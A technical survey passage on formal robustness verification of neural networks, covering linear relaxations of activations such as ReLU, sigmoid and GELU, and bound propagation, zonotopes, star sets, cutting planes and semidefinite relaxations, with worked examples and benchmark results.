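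The subtraction is unnecessary in this case because s never falls below ReLU, so the smoothed margin is already conservative. It is essential for a requirement in the other direction, such as the claim that B's score always exceeds 0. This claim is true of the smoothed network, since s is always positive, but false of the original, which gives B a score of exactly 0 at the input (−1, 0). Subtracting 0.139 from the smoothed network's lower limit takes it below 0, so the method no longer proves the false claim.

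The error also grows with depth. Weights can amplify the error from one layer, and each smoothed activation adds up to ln 2/k more. If ten layers each compute (a + b, a − b) followed by ReLU, the error bound at k = 10 reaches 1,023 × 0.069, or about 71. A larger k reduces the error in proportion, but it also sharpens the bend at 0, which undoes the smoothing.

Some applications require replacing the activations even without verification. Homomorphic encryption lets a server run a network on data it cannot read, but the widely used CKKS scheme supports only addition, multiplication and array rotation, so polynomials must replace the activations. Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026) point out in *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* that each polynomial stays close to its activation only within a chosen range and diverges outside it. Designers usually estimate these ranges from sample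 inputs. The researchers' attack pushed neurons out of range with only small changes to ordinary inputs, corrupting the outputs for about 47% of inputs to a CIFAR-10 network.

One method computes provable limits for every neuron, replaces the activations with polynomials fitted within those limits, and certifies how far the new network's outputs can differ from the original's. Using different polynomials for neurons in the same layer reduced the error by a factor of at least 4.7.

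### The ReLU triangle

A ReLU neuron needs no relaxation if its weighted sum cannot change sign. It returns z when l ≥ 0 and 0 when u ≤ 0. For an unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, the graph runs flat from (l, 0) to the origin and then rises to (u, u). The straight line between the two ends lies above the graph, which gives the following constraints on the output h:

```
h ≥ 0
h ≥ z
h ≤ u·(z - l)/(u - l)
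```

The linear constraints enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (Antal, Masara and Ábrahám, 2023) describes this triangle as the tightest enclosure that convex linear constraints allow. Its area, |l|·u/2, is a convenient measure of how loose the approximation is. In the small network, z1 lies between −2 and 2, so the upper line is 0.5·z1 + 1 and the area is 2. The interval box over the same range, with h1 between 0 and 2, has area 8.

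The area depends on both limits. For a neuron between −0.1 and 2 it is only 0.1, so the relaxation is nearly exact. Halving both limits divides the area by four, which is why much effort in verification goes into tightening the limits of early neurons.

The leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small factor γ instead of setting them to 0, also has a triangle relaxation. Its lower constraints are h ≥ γz and h ≥ z, and its area is 1 − γ times that of the ReLU triangle.

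Many verifiers keep only one of the lower constraints, or replace both with a line between them. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound (*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, 2026), because it is at most 0 when z is negative and at most z when z is positive. With one upper and one lower line per neuron, a verifier can carry the bounds through the layers by substituting one formula into another, without calling a solver.

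Dropping a constraint enlarges the region. The area between the upper line and αz is

```
(u - l)·(u - α·(u + l))/2
```

On the interval from −2 to 2, this area is 4 for every α, twice the area of the triangle. Setting α = 0 gives the smallest area when |l| exceeds u, and α = 1 does so when u exceeds |l|.

### Sigmoid and tanh, case by case

A curved activation has no exact linear pieces, so every neuron with an interval of positive width needs a relaxation. The sigmoid is convex (curves upwards) for negative z and concave (curves downwards) for positive z, so the right bounding lines depend on where the interval lies.

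If l ≥ 0, the sigmoid is concave on the whole interval. The chord, meaning the line between the two endpoints of the graph, lies below it, and every tangent lies above it. On [0, 2], the chord and the tangent at z = 1 give:

```
0.5 + 0.190·z  ≤  sigmoid(z)  ≤  0.535 + 0.197·z
```

The coefficients are rounded outwards because rounding to the nearest digit could make a line cross the curve. The lines are at most 0.05 apart, while the output interval, from 0.5 to 0.881, is 0.381 wide.

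If u ≤ 0, the chord and tangent swap roles. On [−2, 0], the upper line is the chord 0.5 + 0.190z, and a suitable lower line is the tangent at −1, which is 0.465 + 0.197z after rounding.

An interval that straddles the bend at 0 takes more work, because a tangent to the concave part can cut through the convex part further left. The steepest useful upper line starts at the left endpoint of the graph and touches the curve at some point t > 0:

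```
slope of sigmoid at t = (sigmoid(t) - sigmoid(l)) / (t - l)
```

This equation has no closed-form solution, so verifiers find t numerically. On [−2, 2], t is about 0.917, and the upper line is 0.528 + 0.204z. A tangent at any point from t to u is also a valid upper bound. If t lies beyond u, as it does on [−2, 0.5], the chord is the best upper line. By symmetry, the lower line on [−2, 2] is 0.472 + 0.204z.

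Choi, Ivashchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Reachability Analysis of Sigmoidal Neural Networks*, use a rule that avoids the search. They take the smaller of the curve's slopes at l and u, then draw a line with that slope through each endpoint of the graph. The sigmoid is at least this steep everywhere in the interval, so it never falls below the line through the left endpoint or rises above the line through the right endpoint. On [−2, 2], the lower bound is 0.329 + 0.105z and the upper bound is 0.671 + 0.105z.

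In the same paper, a version with up to four constraints per neuron certified up to 40% more images than DeepPoly, which uses two. On the MNIST networks, a version that kept all the constraints and used linear programs to bound each neuron certified at most 17% more images than the four-constraint version, but the four-constraint version was 51 times faster on average.

All of these rules also work for the hyperbolic tangent because it is a rescaled and shifted sigmoid, tanh(z) = 2·sigmoid(2z) − 1.

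### Why the closest line can give a worse bound

A natural rule is to choose the lines that enclose the smallest area. The area under a straight line over an interval equals the interval's width times the line's height at the midpoint. If the activation is concave over the interval, the tangent at the midpoint is therefore the best upper line by this measure, since no valid upper line can be lower there. On [−2, 2], the steep lines with slope 0.204 enclose the smallest area.

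But what matters for a proof is the bound on the network's output, and this can favour a different pair. Suppose the small network had sigmoids instead of ReLUs, with the same z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2. The following upper bounds result:

| Output | True maximum | Steep lines (smallest area) | Flat lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| sigmoid(z1) | 0.881 | 0.936 | 0.881 |
| sigmoid(z1) + sigmoid(z2) | 1.462 | 1.464 | 1.552 |

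A single sigmoid reaches its maximum at z1 = 2, where the flat line touches the curve and the steep line is 0.055 above it. The sum reaches its maximum at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, where both sigmoids have input 1, close to where the steep line touches the curve. The best line for a neuron therefore depends on how later layers use its output.

*Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the choice of lines decides whether a property can be proved. The network has the same two weighted sums and input region, and the property is that one output always exceeds another. The smallest-area lines give a lower bound of −0.079 on the difference between the outputs, so the proof fails. The flat lines give a lower bound of 0.177, which proves the property.

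They also compared three earlier tools on 20 networks by the average distance ε within which each tool could prove robustness. VeriNet, which minimises area, did best on 13, and DeepCert, which follows a slightly different rule, did best on the other seven. The two never differed by more than 3%, so neither rule is much better in general. Zhang and colleagues proved that their own choice of lines is optimal when all weights are non-negative, a narrow case in which plain intervals also give exact limits for each score.

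ReLU networks have the same problem with the lower slope α. For example, the output ReLU(z) − 0.7z has a true minimum of 0 for z between −2 and 1. The smallest-area rule sets α = 0, which gives a lower bound of −0.7. Setting α = 0.7 encloses a larger area, but the terms in z cancel and the bound is exactly 0.

### Tuning the lines

No local rule always finds the best line, so recent verifiers search for the slopes that give the best output bound. α-CROWN, the leading such method, starts from a reasonable set of lines and improves them by gradient descent. Every slope it tries gives a valid relaxation, so the bound is sound whenever the search stops.

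Tuned lines can prove many more inputs robust than fixed lines. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, tested MNIST networks with six layers of 100 neurons on 100 images. On the tanh network, fixed lines proved 18 images robust and tuned lines proved 65. On the sigmoid network, fixed lines proved 53 and tuned lines proved 62. An attack found counterexamples for six images on one network and seven on the other, so many images remained undecided. Splitting the intervals of curved neurons settled nine more on the sigmoid network and none on the tanh network.

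For the sigmoid, tuning is easier if the verifier can calculate the line directly from its slope. Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2024), in *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification*, derived such a formula. The sigmoid's slope at z is 1/(2·(1 + cosh z)), where cosh z = (e^z + e^(−z))/2. For a chosen slope α, the tangent point t and the height β of the line at z = 0 are therefore:

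```
t = arccosh(1/(2α) - 1)      for the upper line
t = -arccosh(1/(2α) - 1)     for the lower line
β = sigmoid(t) - α·t
```

For example, a slope of 0.1966 gives cosh t = 1.543, so t = 1, which is where the tangent used above on [0, 2] touches the curve. The method, α-sig, computes each neuron's permitted range of slopes in advance and then adjusts the slope within that range.

The researchers compared α-sig with α-CROWN on random networks with four hidden layers. In the experiment with equally distributed weights, α-sig gave the tighter bound on all 20 networks with at least 50 neurons per layer, but by only 0.09 to 1.26%. Its bound was looser on six of the ten smaller networks, once by 33%. A likely reason is that α-sig started from plain interval limits for each neuron, while α-CROWN computed better ones. The difference in speed was greater. α-sig took 0.17 seconds against α-CROWN's 38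 for layers of 50 neurons, and 10 seconds against 83 for layers of 1,000. Results on random networks are limited evidence of how many properties of trained networks the method could prove.

Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, found a way to tune lines for almost any activation f. Their method, SLiR, picks a slope m and shifts the line up until it clears the graph:

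```
upper line: m·z + b,   where b = maximum of f(z) - m·z for z in [l, u]
```

The maximum occurs at an endpoint or where the slope of f equals m. For the sigmoid and tanh, formulas give these points exactly. Using the minimum instead gives the lower line.

For sigmoid and tanh, two well-studied activations, the general method SLiR proves about as many images robust as the specialised α-CROWN, but takes longer. On MNIST networks with six layers of 500 neurons, α-CROWN and the exact version of SLiR each proved 33 of 100 images robust with sigmoids. With tanh, SLiR proved 21 and α-CROWN 20. On the sigmoid network, SLiR took 4,966 seconds in total and α-CROWN took 3,185.

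SLiR also restricts the slopes it tries, since a valid line can be needlessly loose. Every slope from 0 to 1 is useful for a ReLU's lower line, but in one example with the LogLog activation, the useful range was only 0.057 to 0.125. When Kern and colleagues allowed a wider range, the number of proofs on a LogLog network fell from 32 to 25.

### Activations that fall before they rise

Many newer networks use Swish (z·sigmoid(z)) or GELU (z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below z). They resemble a smoothed ReLU, but both fall below 0 for negative inputs before rising. *Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity* (2021) places the minimum of Swish at z = −1.2785, where its value is about −0.278.

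Because of this dip, the simple interval rule, which evaluates the activation only at the two ends, can give an unsound bound. On [−3, 0], the endpoint values of Swish are −0.142 and 0, but its minimum is lower and occurs inside the interval. The rule must therefore also evaluate Swish at the turning point whenever that point lies in the interval.

Linear bounds also have to account for the activation's curvature. GELU is convex between −√2 and √2 and concave outside, so a wide interval can contain two inflection points. Shi and colleagues use the chord as the upper line whenever the interval contains 0, which is valid because Φ increases with z. Between 0 and the right end u, z·Φ(z) is at most z·Φ(u), so the graph lies on or below the line from the origin to its right endpoint. Similarly, the graph left of 0 lies on or below the line from the origin to its left endpoint. The chord passes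 above the origin, so it lies on or above both of these lines. The lower line is a tangent. A numerical search finds the range of valid tangent points, and the verifier tunes the point within that range.

For Swish on [−2, 2], the chord is 0.762 + 0.5z and the tangent at 0 is 0.5z, so the lines are 0.762 apart everywhere. They enclose an area of 3.05, compared with 4 for two lines bounding ReLU on the same interval.

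The definition of the activation needs care too. *LinSyn* (2022), which introduced an automatic method for finding linear bounds, writes GELU with a tanh formula:

```
0.5·z·(1 + tanh(√(2/π)·(z + 0.044715·z³)))
```

This formula approximates z·Φ(z), and the two differ by about 0.0005 at z = 2.7. A verifier that bounds one while the network computes the other has replaced the network's activation with a different function, even if its bounding lines are correct for that function.

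Kern and colleagues tested SLiR and α-CROWN on convolutional MNIST networks with such activations. Mish and LiSHT are two other smooth activations. The table gives the number of images out of 100 that were proved robust before and after tuning, and its second column gives the number for which an attack found no counterexample.

| Activation | No counterexample found | α-CROWN, before → after | SLiR, before → after |
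|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 92 | 64 → 70 | 72 → 75 |
| Swish | 86 | 34 → 47 | 76 → 76 |
| Mish | 92 | 0 → 6 | 63 → 66 |
| LiSHT | 95 | 0 → 9 | 81 → 86 |

Most of SLiR's advantage was present before tuning. α-CROWN has no dedicated rule for some of these activations and breaks them into elementary operations, which loosens the bounds. It does have a dedicated rule for GELU, and there the difference is small. On the CIFAR-10 networks, SLiR proved 21 of about 60 images that survived the attack robust with GELU, 23 of about 60 with Swish, and none with LiSHT. Many cases therefore remain undecided when only the bounding lines are improved.

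### Covering the curve in pieces

A verifier can approximate a curve more closely by using a separate line on each short segment of the input range. If each line joins the sigmoid's values at the ends of a segment of width w, the error is at most 0.0121·w², so halving the width divides this bound by four.

The chain of chords is a substitution. The verifier turns it into a relaxation by shifting each chord up and down by its maximum error, which creates a narrow band that contains the whole curve. Pulina and Tacchella's 2010 method similarly covered the sigmoid with linear constraints on short pieces and refined its model by shortening the pieces.

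A network of 20 neurons with five pieces per neuron has 5^20 combinations of pieces, or about 95 trillion. A solver may rule out most of them early, but in the worst case the number it must check grows exponentially with the number of neurons. This is the main reason fast verifiers use a single pair of lines per neuron.

SLiR uses pieces without creating these cases, because the network's relaxation has only two lines per neuron. For an activation with no formula for the points where f has slope m, it builds a piecewise-linear band around the curve once, before tuning starts. It then shifts each candidate line until it clears the band, which only requires checking the ends of the pieces.

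Building the band requires a guarantee about the curve between sampled points. SLiR gets it from a Lipschitz constant, a number K that the steepness of the function never exceeds. Between two samples a distance d apart, the function can differ from the average of the two sampled values by at most K·d/2. The algorithm adds samples where the resulting bound is weakest until the uncertainty is small enough. Adding a new activation therefore requires little more than a value of K. Kern and colleagues implemented a set of activations in 154 lines of code, compared with 1,340 in α-CROWN.

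### Polynomials with bounds built in

Polynomials can follow a curve better than lines, but finding the range of a polynomial is hard in general. Writing it in Bernstein form makes a valid bound easy to read off. On the interval [l, u], with t = (z − l)/(u − l), a polynomial of degree 2 becomes:

```
p(z) = c0·(1 - t)² + c1·2t(1 - t) + c2·t²
```

The three factors that multiply the coefficients are never negative and always add up to 1, so p(z) is a weighted average of c0, c1 and c2. It therefore lies between the smallest and the largest of them. The same holds for any degree.

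These bounds can be loose. On [−2, 2], the coefficients 0, −1 and 2 give a lower bound of −1, but the true minimum is −0.25. Splitting the interval at 0 gives coefficients 0, −0.5 and 0 on the left half and 0, 0.5 and 2 on the right, which raises the lower bound to −0.5. *BernBRS* (2026) notes that the coefficients on a smaller interval are always weighted averages of the old ones, so shrinking the interval never loosens the bounds. Converting the coefficients takes a number of operations proportional to the square of the degree.

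*BERN-NN* (Khedr, 2022) uses such polynomials to bound existing ReLU networks. On [−2, 2], taking the values of ReLU at −2, 0 and 2 as coefficients gives (z + 2)²/8. This curve never falls below ReLU and exceeds it by at most 0.5, half the largest gap between ReLU and the triangle's upper line. Lowering the curve by 0.5 gives a valid lower bound, so the two parabolas form a relaxation. BERN-NN could process networks of more than 1,000 neurons in under two minutes.

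Another approach is to use Bernstein polynomials as the network's activations from the start. *Exponential Approximation Rates and Parameter Efficiency of Learnable Bernstein Activations* (2026) describes these networks, called DeepBern-Nets. Training adjusts the polynomials' coefficients along with the network's weights. Because the polynomial is the actual activation, the verifier has no error to add for approximating it. It still loses precision if it bounds each neuron separately, as interval arithmetic does.

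Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry (2025), in *RampoNN*, chose these networks to model physical systems, such as a water tank and a car engine, because their outputs are easy to bound. A guarantee about the real system also needs a limit on the difference between the system and its model, which the researchers assume is given. Similarly, if a network already trained with another activation is switched to Bernstein activations, any proof has to account for the change in its outputs.

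## How are linear bounds and sets carried through the layers?

A pair of lines around an activation bounds one neuron's output in terms of its own weighted sum. To bound the margin, a verifier has to combine the lines of all the neurons. Linear bound propagation starts from the margin and works backwards, substituting these lines until only the inputs remain. Zonotope and star-set methods start with a shape that contains the input region and push it forwards one layer at a time.

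### Backward substitution

Two closely related methods established the backward approach. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN, and Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, introduced DeepPoly. To find a lower bound on the margin, both take these steps:

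1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden neurons.
2. Replace each neuron with its lower line if its coefficient is positive and with its upper line if its coefficient is negative. Each replacement can then only lower the total.
3. Replace each weighted sum z in those lines with its formula in the neurons one layer earlier, and collect terms.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the inputs remain.
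5. Evaluate the formula at the worst corner of the box, where each input with a positive coefficient is at its lower limit and each input with a negative coefficient is at its upper limit.

In the two-input network, both hidden neurons have the upper line 0.5·z + 1:

```
margin = 2.6 - h1 - h2
       ≥ 2.6 - (0.5·z1 + 1) - (0.5·z2 + 1)
       = 0.6 - 0.5·(x1 + x2) - 0.5·(x1 - x2)
       = 0.6 - x1
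       ≥ -0.4        at x1 = 1
```

The two contributions of x2 cancel, which does not happen in interval arithmetic. The same calculation shows that h1 + h2 is at most x1 + 2, and therefore at most 3, compared with 4 from interval arithmetic and a true maximum of 2. The bound on the margin has improved from −1.4 to −0.4, but the verdict is still "unknown".

The lines themselves depend on each neuron's limits l and u, so the verifier has to find those first. It works through the layers in order and treats each hidden neuron as if it were an output, with its own backward substitution. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a network that starts with the same two neurons and adds another layer:

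```
z3 = h1 + h2          h3 = ReLU(z3)
z4 = h1 - h2          h4 = ReLU(z4)

first score = h3 + h4 + 1          second score = h4
```

Substitution puts z3 between 0 and 3, so h3 equals z3 and needs no relaxation, and it puts z4 between −2 and 2, so h4 is unstable. When the scores are bounded separately, the first lies between 1 and 5.5 and the second between 0 and 2. These ranges overlap, so they don't show which score is higher. Subtracting the second score from the first cancels h4 and leaves h1 + h2 + 1, which is at least 1, so the first class always has the higher score.

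For a network of m layers with n neurons each, one substitution takes about mn² operations. Repeating it for every neuron takes about m²n³ operations, roughly the number for plain interval arithmetic multiplied by the number of neurons. CROWN could still bound a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. DeepPoly can stop the substitution at an intermediate layer and use the limits already known for that layer. This saves time but loosens the bound, and stopping immediately gives plain interval arithmetic.

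### Choosing the lower slopes

Backward substitution uses a single lower line for each unstable ReLU, with a slope α between 0 and 1, because keeping both h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z would give a sum of p such neurons 2^p lower bounds. For h1 + h2, these would be 0, z1, z2 and z1 + z2.

CROWN and DeepPoly therefore choose slope 0 or 1 for each neuron, whichever encloses the smaller area. In the small network the areas are equal, and the two methods break the tie differently. With the same slope for both neurons, the lower bound is:

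```
h1 + h2 ≥ α·z1 + α·z2 = 2α·x1 ≥ -2α
```

CROWN's rule picks α = 1 and gives −2, while DeepPoly's picks α = 0 and gives the exact minimum, 0.

Choosing slopes neuron by neuron helped noticeably on larger networks. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, gave the lower line the same slope as the upper one. On a CIFAR-10 network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons, CROWN raised the average distance within which it could prove robustness by 26%, from 0.00134 to 0.00169 per pixel, which is still less than half of one brightness step.

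α-CROWN instead tunes the slopes for the best final bound. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, write this problem as follows, where g(α)·x + h(α) is the formula that backward substitution produces:

```
best bound = maximum over slopes α in [0, 1] of
             ( minimum over inputs x in the region of g(α)·x + h(α) )
```

The worst corner of the box gives the inner minimum directly. For the outer maximum, the verifier uses projected gradient ascent. It calculates how the bound changes with each slope, moves the slopes in the direction that raises the bound, and resets any slope outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearer end. In the example, the bound −2α has gradient −2. Starting from α = 1 with a step size of 0.25, the first step gives α = 0.5 and a bound of −1, and the second gives α = 0 and a bound of 0. A third step would move α to −0.5, so the verifier resets it to 0.

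Tuning does not improve the margin of −0.4 in this network, because that bound uses only upper lines. In deeper networks, the slopes of early neurons affect the limits of later ones, and therefore their upper lines too. *Fast and Complete* (2020) introduced this kind of gradient-based tightening as part of a verifier that splits problems into cases. On massively parallel hardware, that verifier was up to five times as fast as other leading tools of its time.

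### Zonotopes

A zonotope is a centrally symmetric shape that can represent how neurons vary together. Abu-Haeyeh, Bartelsmeier and colleagues, in *Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks With Device Mismatch Variations*, define it as the set of all points of this form:

```
c + β1·g1 + β2·g2 + ... + βp·gp        with each β between -1 and 1
```

The vector c is the centre, the vectors g are the generators, and the numbers β are the noise symbols. Each vector has one entry per neuron, and all the neurons share the same noise symbols. A linear layer Wz + b transforms a zonotope exactly, because it turns the centre into Wc + b and each generator g into Wg. A neuron's limits are its entry in c plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its entries in the generators.

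An unstable ReLU requires an approximation. DeepZ, the system that Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, introduced for ReLU, tanh and sigmoid networks, encloses the activation between two parallel lines. The neuron becomes the line halfway between them, plus a new noise symbol that covers the gap:

```
h = a·z + b/2 + (b/2)·β_new        a = u/(u - l),  b = -u·l/(u - l)
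```

In the small network, β1 and β2 stand for the inputs x1 and x2, and both neurons have a = 0.5 and b = 1:

```
z1 = β1 + β2          h1 = 0.5 + 0.5·β1 + 0.5·β2 + 0.5·β3
z2 = β1 - β2          h2 = 0.5 + 0.5·β1 - 0.5·β2 + 0.5·β4

h1 + h2 = 1 + β1 + 0.5·β3 + 0.5·β4        in [-1, 3]
```

The upper limit of 3 matches the result of backward substitution. The lower limit of −1 is too low, since h1 + h2 is never negative. It is the bound −2α with α = 0.5, the slope the lower line must have to be parallel to the upper one. PyRAT, the verifier of Lemesle and colleagues, runs interval arithmetic alongside other methods and intersects the results, which would give [0, 3] here.

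Operations on a zonotope take time at least proportional to the number of neurons times the number of noise symbols. Every unstable ReLU and every sigmoid neuron adds a symbol, so these operations take longer as depth grows. PyRAT can merge symbols to limit their number. The merged zonotope still contains every actual output, but it is larger.

Noise symbols can also represent uncertainty in the network itself. Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues verified networks built as analog circuits, in which small manufacturing differences change each neuron's output by some percentage. They gave each neuron its own symbol for this deviation. For an MNIST network, the analysis took 0.76 seconds, compared with about 45 hours for the usual circuit simulations. When neuron outputs could vary by up to three standard deviations, the zonotopes contained 99.99% of the simulated outputs. The guarantee covers only deviations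 within the chosen range, which the researchers estimated from simulations.

### Star sets

A star set has a centre and generators like a zonotope, but its variables must also satisfy linear inequalities. Lemesle and colleagues use a very similar representation, which they call a constrained zonotope. Linear layers remain exact. Each unstable ReLU adds the inequalities h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, which restrict the set to the triangle instead of the region between two parallel lines. In the small network, these inequalities raise the lower limit of h1 + h2 from −1 to 0, while the upper limit remains 3.

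The added precision makes a neuron's limits harder to compute, because the verifier must now solve a linear program, which optimises a linear objective under linear constraints. *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reduces the number of these programs by first estimating the limits from the variables' ranges alone.

PyRAT instead uses multipliers. To bound h1 + h2 from below, it picks a number λ ≥ 0 and uses ordinary zonotope arithmetic to compute a lower bound on (h1 + h2) − λ·h1 − λ·h2. This is also a lower bound on h1 + h2 because h1 and h2 are never negative. The bound is −1 with λ = 0, −0.5 with λ = 0.5, and 0 with λ = 1. In general, each inequality has its own multiplier, which PyRAT tunes by gradient ascent, and any non-negative values give a valid bound.

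Star sets can also give exact results. Cutting a star along z = 0 only adds an inequality, and ReLU is linear on each side of the cut. The number of stars can double with every unstable neuron, however. Tran and colleagues compared the options on properties 3 and 4 of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which concern an intruder directly ahead:

| Method | Property 3 proved | Time | Property 4 proved | Time |
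|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotope | 2 | 3 s | 1 | 5 s |
| Approximate star | 29 | 52 s | 32 | 19 s |
| Exact star | 42 | 1,371 s | 42 | 470 s |

The exact method also showed that the remaining three networks violate both properties. General polyhedra could represent the same sets, but passing them through a linear layer takes a lot of computation, and the polyhedron method timed out on most of the networks. The tool ReluVal splits the input region and uses bounds that take less computation. It also settled all 45 networks, in 416 seconds for property 3 and 27 seconds for property 4, so more precise sets are not always the best use of computing time.

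### The convex relaxation barrier

Backward substitution, zonotopes and approximate stars all give an upper limit of 3 for h1 + h2, and no other choice of lines would lower it. At the input (1, 0), z1 = z2 = 1, and the triangle allows each neuron any output from 1 to 0.5·1 + 1 = 1.5. The combination h1 = h2 = 1.5 therefore satisfies every constraint, although the network returns h1 = h2 = 1. Any method that relaxes each ReLU separately in terms of its weighted sum must allow this combination.

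Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) studied how much this matters in practice in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. They placed the existing verifiers based on linear relaxations in one framework and computed the best bound it allows for ReLU networks, in experiments that took more than 22 years of processor time. On various MNIST and CIFAR networks, trained normally or for robustness, the optimal bounds barely narrowed the gap between the robustness that fast verifiers could prove and the limit on robustness found by attacks. They concluded that there is an inherent barrier to tight verification with this whole class of methods.

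One way past it still treats neurons one at a time, but uses more information about each. The triangle describes h1 only in terms of z1 and ignores the limits on x1 and x2 individually. Since x1 is at most 1, ReLU(x1 + x2) is at most 1 + x2, which is never negative. Similarly, ReLU(x1 − x2) is at most 1 − x2. Adding the two inequalities gives:

```
h1 + h2 ≤ (1 + x2) + (1 - x2) = 2
```

This is the exact maximum, and it proves that B is unreachable. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops inequalities of this kind. Their number grows exponentially with the number of inputs to a neuron, so the verifier has to search for the useful ones. A fast propagation algorithm that used them proved more than the strongest possible method subject to the barrier.

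### Joint constraints on several neurons

A multi-neuron relaxation adds constraints that involve several activations, such as h1 + h2 ≤ 2. To derive this constraint, a verifier can find an upper bound on h1 + h2 for each of the four sign combinations of z1 and z2, then keep the largest, which is 2. After that, it can discard the cases and use the constraint to prove that the margin is at least 0.6, which is its true minimum.

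*Beta-CROWN* (2021), which introduced a way to include case splits in bound propagation, lists kPoly, OptC2V and PRIMA as strong verifiers that use multi-neuron relaxations. These relaxations require a lot of computation because a network has many groups of neurons and each group can have many constraints.

*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* reduces computation by applying joint constraints to only two or three neurons at a time. The method first runs DeepPoly. If that fails to prove the property, it scores the unstable neurons by how much they affect the output bounds and picks the highest-scoring ones from a single layer. Each joint constraint combines the neurons with coefficients −1, 0 or 1, which gives 4 useful combinations for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. The method bounds each combination separately for every choice of the neurons' linear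 pieces and keeps the loosest result, as in the example above. Linear programs then use the new constraints to tighten the limits throughout the network.

The researchers added the method to an existing verifier, Marabou, and tested it on 344 robustness queries for small MNIST networks, with a limit of 235 minutes per query. They changed only the initial bounds, and Marabou used DeepPoly for all later ones. The comparison includes a version that generates joint constraints for nearly all unstable neurons:

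| Network | Queries | DeepPoly | Partial | Nearly all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 layers of 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 layers of 100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 layers of 28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and max | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, multiplication and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |
| Total solved | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

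The partial method solved 99 more queries than DeepPoly, but 65 of them came from a single network. The method with full joint constraints was usually too slow, though it solved all 36 queries on the network with multiplication and softmax. The average time per solved query was 619 seconds for the partial method, 751 for DeepPoly and 4,622 for the full method. These averages cover different sets of queries, so they are weak evidence of relative speed on the same problem. DeepPoly was faster on many easy queries because the extra constraints were unnecessary.

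### Cutting planes

A cutting plane is an inequality that every real behaviour of the network satisfies but some false solution of the relaxation violates. For example, the constraint h1 + h2 ≤ 2 rules out the false solution h1 = h2 = 1.5. The name comes from integer programming, where solvers add such inequalities step by step. The verifiers GCP-CROWN and BICCOS find cuts with mixed-integer programming solvers and include them in bound propagation.

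A cut can enter backward substitution through a multiplier λ ≥ 0, as the inequalities of a star set do:

```
margin ≥ 2.6 - (h1 + h2) + λ·(h1 + h2 - 2)
```

The added term is never positive, so any lower bound on the right-hand side is also a lower bound on the margin. For λ between 0 and 1, replacing the neurons with their upper lines gives a lower bound of −0.4 + λ. At λ = 1, the neurons cancel and the bound reaches the exact value of 0.6. Raising λ above 1 loosens the bound.

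### Semidefinite relaxations

Semidefinite relaxations keep track of products of neurons as well as the neurons themselves. They start from an exact description of ReLU, given for example in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025):

```
h ≥ 0        h ≥ z        h·(h - z) = 0
```

The last equation forces h to be either 0 or z. It is quadratic, so the relaxation introduces a matrix with one entry for each product of two variables, and the equation is linear in these entries. When the entries equal the actual products, the matrix has rank one and is positive semidefinite, which means that the square of any linear combination of the variables, computed from the entries, is never negative. Dropping the rank condition leaves a convex problem that standard solvers can handle.

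For the small network, a short calculation gives the resulting bound. Let w = h − z/2 for each neuron, so that the quadratic equation becomes w² = z²/4. Then:

```
w1² + w2² = (z1² + z2²)/4 = (x1² + x2²)/2 ≤ 1
w1 + w2   ≤ √2
h1 + h2   = x1 + w1 + w2 ≤ 1 + √2 ≈ 2.414
```

The margin is therefore at least 0.186, which proves that B is unreachable. This improves on the triangle because the first line limits the two neurons together.

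The matrix in a semidefinite relaxation has a row and a column for every variable, and the solution time grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons. According to Chiu and colleagues, these relaxations remain impractical for networks of more than about 10,000 neurons, even with the best solvers. Their method, SDP-CROWN, uses the semidefinite calculation to improve only the constant term in bound propagation, and adds one parameter per layer.

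SDP-CROWN is designed for ball-shaped input regions, which limit the total Euclidean size of the change rather than the change to each pixel. Ordinary bound propagation builds its lines for the box around the ball. With n inputs, the corners of that box are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface is. For −ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2) on a disc of radius 1, ordinary propagation gives the lower line −0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 − 1. SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes but raises the constant from −1 to −0.707. The new line's minimum over the disc is −1.414, the same as the function's.

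Chiu and colleagues tested several verifiers on 200 images per network. The table shows the share of images classified correctly and proved robust, with the average time per image:

| Method | Small MNIST network | CIFAR-10 network, 65,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 1.5% (1.2 s) | 2.5% (47 s) |
| Triangle constraints, solved exactly | 9% (75 s) | too slow |
| β-CROWN, with case splits | 36% (302 s) | 5% (289 s) |
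| GCP-CROWN, with case splits and cuts | 41% (173 s) | 6% (286 s) |
| SDP-CROWN | 32.5% (2.5 s) | 63.5% (73 s) |
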